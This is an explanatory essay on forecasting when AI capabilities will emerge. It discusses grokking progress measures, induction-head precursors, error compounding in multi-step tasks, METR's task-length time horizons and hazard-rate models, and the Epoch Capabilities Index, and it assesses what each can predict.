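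The researchers trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of the training pairs right but did badly on the pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This late jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network did the sums. It turned each number into an angle, combined the angles of the two inputs, and gave each possible answer $c$ a score close to a weighted sum of terms of the form

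$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

over five values of $k$, called *frequencies*, which were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, every term equals 1. A single frequency wouldn't be reliable, because wrong answers can score almost as well. An answer that is off by 8 gets 0.998 at frequency 14, for instance, but −0.99 at frequency 35.

This analysis gave two measures. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when its output keeps only the five frequencies. *Excluded loss* is its loss on the training pairs when only those five are removed. Between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the ordinary losses on seen and unseen pairs stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose, which shows that the network was relying less on memorised answers, and the restricted loss began to fall. Performance on unseen pairs jumped only afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised.

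Both measures start to move thousands of epochs before the jump, but nobody could have calculated them during training, because they depend on the five frequencies found in the finished network. The frequencies also change from run to run. In three runs that differed only in their seed, the networks used six, five and seven frequencies, and no frequency appeared in all three. Someone watching a new run could look for frequencies that were getting stronger, but only if they already knew that the network would use frequencies to solve the task.

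Nanda and colleagues tracked two other quantities that require less knowledge of the solution. One measures how much the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, whichever those are, but it rose sharply only around the time of the jump. The other is the sum of the squared weights, which anyone can compute without understanding the solution. It fell gradually before the jump and faster during it.

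Even with these measures, the researchers say they can't predict when the jump will happen, because they have no general theory of what value a measure must reach before it. The measures are also hard to reuse on other tasks, since *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on their work, notes that Fourier transforms, the mathematics behind the frequencies, are specific to modular addition.

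### Using a known mechanism on new runs

Once researchers have found a measure by studying one training run, they may be able to use it to make predictions in the next. Howe (2026) tested this in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* with induction heads, which help a model continue repeated text. Researchers already knew that an induction head depends on a *previous-token head*, which attends to the previous token and forms first.

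Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed. The previous-token head appeared a median of 975 steps before the copying ability, or about 15% of the run. The best threshold on the training loss put the runs in order equally well, but the loss crossed it a median of only 50 steps before the ability appeared.

Howe then applied the rule to new runs without changing it. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all ten runs with a wider network and in nine of ten with a different artificial language. But the window did not hold for every training setup, since halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the head appearing and the ability appearing.

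The rule failed completely in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. The previous-token head formed in ten runs in that language that could not develop the copying ability. Parts of a task can improve because they are useful elsewhere, so a forecaster who tracks only one part may predict an ability that never develops. Howe eliminated the false alarms by also requiring an early trace of the copying behaviour itself.

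Measures not based on the mechanism did worse. On a grokking task, one of them seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but in a confirmation test it raised false alarms and turned out to have been detecting mostly Howe's changes to the training. The overall size of the weights forecast grokking well under ordinary training, but its median warning fell to zero when Howe's changes to the training controlled that size.

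These results come from a single-author preprint on small models, and Howe claims success only for named abilities with known precursors. The forecasts are also for a later point in the same training run, whereas developers want to know what a larger model will do. If an ability is emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues, smaller models lack it, so researchers can't study how a small trained model performs it. Nanda and colleagues suggest that understanding small models could still help researchers design measures that track part of a larger model's behaviour. This approach seems most promising for abilities that small models already have in a simpler form.

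### How errors in the list affect the forecast

Suppose a forecaster does have a list of steps and multiplies their success rates. The table shows the result when all steps are equally reliable.

| Number of steps | Each step succeeds 96% of the time | 97% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44% | 54% | 67% |
| 50 | 13% | 22% | 36% |
| 100 | 2% | 5% | 13% |

If a task has 50 steps and a model succeeds at each one 97% of the time, the forecast success rate for the whole task is 22%. An error of one percentage point in the success rate of each step changes that forecast to either 13% or 36%. Measuring a 97% rate to within one point at 95% confidence takes about 1,100 trials. With 100 trials, the margin is about three points, and the forecast could be anything from about 5% to nearly 100%. A forecaster also has to predict the success rate for a model that doesn't exist yet, which adds to the error.

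These differences also affect timing. Going from 96% to 98% accuracy per step roughly halves the loss on each step. If that loss halves with every tenfold increase in compute, the improvement takes one tenfold increase. If it falls by only 11% each time, as the loss on general text does, the improvement takes about six.

The number of steps matters just as much if the forecaster applies one typical success rate to all of them. At 97% per step, the forecast for the whole task is 54% with 20 steps and 5% with 100. The forecaster doesn't need to count single steps if they can test longer stretches of the task directly. A five-step stretch would succeed about 86% of the time, and the forecast for ten of them in a row is 22%, the same as for 50 single steps.

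Leaving out a hard step distorts a forecast more than leaving out an easy one. Suppose a task requires 50 steps that each succeed 97% of the time and one more that succeeds 10% of the time. A forecaster who misses the hard step will predict a 22% success rate when the true rate is 2%. Later progress on the task will depend mostly on that step, which nobody is measuring.

A rough forecast can still be useful. Whether the answer is 13% or 36%, a developer learns that a model now scoring almost zero may soon succeed fairly often, which may be enough reason to prepare safeguards.

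### Tasks that experts can break down

People can already do most of the tasks on which researchers test language models, and they can often describe how. An accountant can list the steps in a tax return even if no model has completed one. So when Barak writes about not knowing the parts "before we solve the task", it matters whether the task is unsolved by people or only by models.

The parts of tasks like these are known, so a tester with such a list can give the model the correct results of the earlier steps and ask it only for the next one. This comes close to measuring the conditional probabilities in the product formula, even if the model has never finished the whole task.

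Experts' lists can be incomplete, though, because people leave out things they do without thinking, such as noticing that a figure looks wrong or deciding what to do next. This helps to explain why the fine-tuned model in the second Skill-Mix study did so much worse on pairs of skills than its single-skill scores implied. The researchers had listed all the skills, but not the work of fitting two of them into one short text.

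### Reference solutions instead of lists

Patel and colleagues score models on an expert's written solution, so nobody has to list the skills it requires. This is a good reply to the claim that a forecaster needs to know the parts of a task.

A model's average loss on written solutions is less convincing evidence of its ability when a task depends on one difficult idea. Following a solution is easier than inventing it, because the expert's idea is already on the page when the model predicts what comes next. Suppose a 500-token proof depends on one unexpected choice, made in a single token. If the model gives that token a probability of one in a thousand, this adds 6.9 to the total loss but only 0.014 to the average. Another model might have a lower average loss because it predicts the routine tokens slightly better, but be even less likely to find the idea.

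Patel and colleagues partly address this by weighting rare or uncertain tokens more heavily, but a token can also be uncertain because several wordings would work. Reliably picking out the decisive tokens would require knowing which parts of the solution matter, which is the original problem. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* raises a similar concern about progress measures in general, which can change predictably without tracking the ability itself.

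Fine-tuning doesn't need a list of the task's parts either, but it does need solved examples. The forecasts that Snell and colleagues could check also fall short of the factor of ten in Barak's conclusion.

### Other routes to the same answer

Models don't have to solve a task the way people do. A person asked to break addition modulo 113 into steps would probably list adding the digits, carrying where necessary, comparing the total with 113, and subtracting 113 if the total is too large. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed did none of this, so an expert's list of steps, though accurate for people, would not have helped forecast that network's progress.

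Different networks can also solve the same task differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work in which transformers learned one of two methods for modular addition. The "Clock" method resembles how people read a clock, while the "Pizza" method is unfamiliar to people. Even in ordinary addition of long numbers, transformers can handle the digits in parallel and use different methods for different positions.

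When a task can be done in several ways, a model can fail at a part that one way requires and still complete the task. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step can be done in two ways, each way works 80% of the time, and the model can tell when the first way has failed and try the second. If the two ways fail independently, the model completes each step 96% of the time and the whole task 13% of the time. A forecaster who knew of only one way to do each step would predict about one success in 70,000 attempts.

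The existence of several routes to a solution weakens Barak's claim that a model must get every part right, but it doesn't make forecasting easier. The forecaster would have to know the parts of every route a model might take. Missing a route makes the forecast too low, and for a dangerous ability, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high.

The model's route to a solution matters less when a task has fixed intermediate results. If a model has to produce a working parser before it can build the rest of a program, testers can check the parser regardless of how the model wrote it.

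### Where the argument is strong and where it is weak

The strength of the argument depends on what a forecaster can measure before any model does the task reliably.

| Kind of task | What a forecaster can measure beforehand | Strength of Barak's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Models already succeed occasionally | The success rate on the whole task | Weak |
| A fixed procedure with results that testers can check | The success rate on each step, given correct earlier results | Weak, though small errors multiply |
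| People have written solutions, but models never succeed | How well a model predicts the solutions | Moderate, because nobody knows how good the prediction has to be |
| A long, open-ended task with many possible routes | Success on the steps that somebody has thought of | Fairly strong |
| Nobody has solved the task | Performance on tasks that seem similar | Strong |

The argument is strongest for tasks like open problems in mathematics. An open problem has no known solution to score a model against and no solved example to fine-tune it on. Mathematicians may have a plan for solving it, and they can test a model on each step. But they don't know whether the plan works, so a model that performs every step perfectly might still fail. Once someone finds a proof, researchers can list its parts and test older models to measure how gradually they were improving at each one.

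## Task length and combined benchmark scores as smoother measures

A forecaster who can't list the skills or steps a task requires can still compare its difficulty with that of other tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ranks tasks by how long people take to do them. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from about 40 benchmarks into one number. Both measures have risen fairly steadily for years, even while scores on single tests jumped. But the forecaster still has to work out what a given value means for a particular ability.

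### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR introduced the *50% time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that a model completes successfully half the time.

To find it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then gives the model a set of tools and runs it six times on each task. Finally, it fits an S-shaped curve to the success rate:

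$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to complete a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR hires to do the tasks also know less about each project than someone who works on it every day, so an expert on the project would probably take less time.

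The horizon can rise smoothly because the original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. A model could do some of them easily and others not at all, and as models improved, they could complete longer tasks. Longer tasks also have more steps in which errors can accumulate, so task length partly reflects the number of steps even when no one has counted them.

### How fast the horizon has grown

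The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved from a set of 170 tasks to one of 228, called Time Horizon 1.1. The doubling time now depends heavily on where the trend line starts. The last column of the table applies each rate to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks.

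| Period | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| During 2024, as estimated in 2025 | 4 months | 8 times | 43 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 92 hours |

The measured growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or growth of about 10 times a year, compared with 17 times on the new set. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

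Errors in the human completion times affect the horizons more than the trend. If every task's listed length were twice what it should be, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by varying how the analysis treats the human times. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of four months, that would change the date at which models reach a given length by about five months. A bias that grows with task length could also change the doubling time. This would happen if METR had given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't check whether it had.

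### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, but by early 2026 it was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models to fail. It put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, at about 12 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its abilities. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

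Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of 16-hour tasks and $\beta$ is 0.6. The fitted curve then crosses 50% at about 31 hours, where there are no tasks to check it. If the model instead succeeds on 70%, the crossing moves to about 66 hours. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a difference of ten percentage points is about three tasks. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest.

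Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

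This allows a rough check on the earlier trends. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a little over nine months later. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the 196-day doubling time would have predicted about 15 hours for Astra, a four-month doubling time 27 hours, and an 89-day doubling time 48 hours. A 40-hour week falls between the last two predictions. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to about 12, a range of about two doublings, and the two horizons come from different sets of tasks. The comparison therefore favours the two faster trends over the slowest one, but is too rough to show which of the two is more accurate.

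### A trend over dates is not a scaling curve

The horizontal axis of METR's chart is each model's release date. Between releases, developers changed model size, training data and training methods, and they taught models to reason at length before answering. METR also changed the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and carries out its actions. The new harness made little difference here, as the horizon of Opus 4.5 on the old tasks went from 289 minutes to 270.

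Unlike a scaling curve for one family of models, METR's trend shows what the whole industry has achieved by any means, including methods invented after the trend began. It can't show whether an ability is emergent as Wei and colleagues define it, and extending it assumes that developers will keep finding improvements at the same pace.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that overall, Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the underlying figures reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research. Outsiders can't check much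 of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The same data points can also look like a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could show a single step up at Mythos, with the same slope before and after it. Acceleration is the better description once the unreleased models are included. The two readings give quite different forecasts, and the results for the unreleased models, which help to distinguish them, were not public.

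### A constant chance of failure

A horizon at 50% doesn't show when a model will be reliable. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to get from one to the other. He assumed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. By the product formula, success then declines exponentially with length:

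$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon $h$ works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. To find the 80% horizon, set $P$ to 0.8:

$$t_{80} = h\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{0.8}\right) \approx 0.32\,h$$

If this were right, one measurement would be enough to calculate the whole curve, so a forecast of the 50% horizon would also give the horizon at every other level of reliability.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. That predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The figures in *tdko's Shortform* (2025) for two earlier OpenAI models also fall below the prediction, though by less. The fourth column of the table uses a revised model with a parameter $k$ of 0.6.

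| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon, constant failure rate | Predicted 80% horizon, $k = 0.6$ | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 14 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 21 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 44 min | 27 min |

From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. So whether Opus 4.5 was a leap depends on how much reliability a user needs.

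Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton used a curve with one more parameter, which we can write as

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives the original model, and when $k$ is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every language model, mostly near 0.6, and they hardly changed as language models improved over the years. For people, $k$ was about 0.37.

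With $k = 0.6$, the predicted 80% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon. This ratio fits GPT-5 fairly well, but it is too low for o3 and still too high for Opus 4.5, where it predicts 44 minutes and the measured horizon is 27. A lower $k$ would explain Opus 4.5's results perfectly, but Hamilton's estimate of its $k$ was similar to the others. This puzzled Ord, who suspects noise because there isn't much data on any one model.

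The numbers are consistent with that. If $k$ is 0.6, an 80% horizon of 27 minutes implies a 50% horizon of about three hours, well inside METR's interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply a 50% horizon of 84 minutes, outside that interval. METR takes both horizons from the same fitted curve, so the 27-minute figure isn't a separate measurement of success on 27-minute tasks.

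A falling failure rate might mean that models make most of their fatal mistakes early, for example by misunderstanding what the task requires. It could also come from mixing different kinds of task. Suppose that half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours, each with a constant failure rate. The 50% horizon across all the tasks is then 4.9 hours. The constant-rate formula would predict an 80% horizon of about 95 minutes, but the true value is 43 minutes. The easier tasks make up a growing share of the surviving attempts, so the overall failure rate falls even though the rate for each kind of task stays constant.

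METR's results suggest that such mixing is common. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on the rest. A 50% success rate is therefore a poor guide to the chance of success on most individual tasks near the horizon.

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks. Even at 80% reliability, the difference between 93 and 27 minutes corresponds to about seven months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

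### Forty benchmarks on one scale

Length is one way to put different tasks on the same scale. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) uses the pattern of scores instead. It relies on item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, fits one scale that holds both the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$. With a slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark, the expected score has the form

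$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Because all the benchmarks are on the same scale, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The index can keep rising because new benchmarks measure progress after models reach the maximum score on old ones.

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best ECI score grew by about 15 points a year after April 2024. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Both rates roughly agree with METR's trend. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon, so 14 or 15 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. Some agreement is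 expected, because both measures follow the same models and depend on tasks that a computer can grade.

The index can grow steadily while scores on single benchmarks jump, because some benchmarks have steeper curves than others. Epoch AI notes that when a benchmark's curve is steep, a small increase in capability raises the score a lot. The next table shows how a model family that gains 15 index points a year would score on two invented benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 150.

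| ECI of the best model | Benchmark with slope 0.1 | Benchmark with slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 5% | 0% |
| 135 | 18% | 0.06% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 165 | 82% | 99.9% |

The formula is smooth on both benchmarks, but forecasting with it requires knowing the difficulty and the slope before the score rises.

### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

A forecaster would have needed that for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the highest score by a leading model at its release in March 2026 was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness.

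At 15 points a year, the ECI frontier rises by about seven points in half a year. If a score rises from 0.50% to 62.7% over those seven points, the slope is about 0.8. A forecaster in March had only the 0.50% score, from which the 50% mark is about five months away with a slope of 0.8 and three and a half years away with a slope of 0.1. Even a perfect forecast of the index would not have shown which slope was right. A score of exactly zero would have been even less informative, because it fits any difficulty that is high enough.

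Scores also depended heavily on whether the test let a model keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% and claims that the model saturates the benchmark. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that this score came from a second harness, which lets Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next. The Standard harness removes that reasoning after every move so that models from different companies face the same conditions. The same model therefore scored 37 percentage points higher because of a change in harness, which no index of model capability would record.

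ECI also reduces a model's benchmark scores to one number, which Epoch AI itself calls over-simplified. If a model is unusually good at programming and unusually bad at unfamiliar games, its index lies between the two and predicts neither well. The 17-task average that Gadre and colleagues forecast has the same weakness.

### What forecasters expected

Expert forecasts of AI progress have been both too high and too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with strong forecasting records, wrote in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

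The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect very fast change, published its scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. A commenter in the thread where tdo posted the GPT-5 figures read one of its curves as putting the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. Opus 4.5, released that November, reached 27 minutes. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview at about four hours in early 2026. The forecast was about nine times too high for the end of 2025 but only some months early, because the horizon was growing so quickly.

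The same group was then surprised in the opposite direction, by faster progress than it had forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from METR's report on Anthropic that AI has sped up the company's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The group now considers progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. The 1.7 figure is itself an estimate with a wide margin of error, so this one surprise is weak evidence that the group's model was badly wrong.

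In the same month, Naam argued that *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real research tasks that models can complete by a factor of more than 100. Both verdicts can be correct, because Naam's concerns the tasks that a company's staff give to a model, while the other concerns the company's pace of progress. A scenario can be ahead of events on one measure and behind them on another, so a good or bad record on an aggregate measure is weak evidence about forecasts of one ability.

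### Dating one ability

A developer could estimate when models will be able to do a particular 40-hour task by extending METR's trend to 40 hours. This gives a reasonable central guess for clearly defined software tasks like those in METR's set.

The spread around that guess is large, even if the trend holds exactly. With $k = 0.6$, models complete 20% of attempts at tasks of a given length when their 50% horizon is about a quarter of that length, and 80% when it is about 6.6 times that length. Going from 20% to 80% requires the horizon to grow by a factor of 27, which takes about 19 months if it doubles every four months. Some tasks of that length will become reliable near the start of those 19 months and others near the end or later, and the horizon doesn't show which.

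Outside software, the date could be much further off. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a looser version of the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, and found similar exponential trends at different levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some field is a tenth of the one for software and grows at the same rate, that field is 13 months behind. If it is a thousandth, the delay is more than three years. Estimating the delay for a particular field requires measuring its horizon, which again requires tasks that models can already do.

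Records from inside AI companies show that models' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its models' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. When OpenAI divided the work by type instead of length, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

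Naam compares such records with the horizons that ECI implies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. The horizons implied by ECI are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from how METR times people, since an expert who knows a project may be up to ten times as fast as someone new to it. Even a tenfold correction would leave the ECI horizons three or four times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If so, no fixed correction would convert benchmark horizons into real-task horizons.

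Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes a November update in which METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same models have a horizon on checkable tasks that is close to a working week or has reached it. Someone who assumed that models gain an ability once their horizon passes the time a person needs for it would have expected both abilities by now, and could not have used the horizon to predict how much longer they will take.
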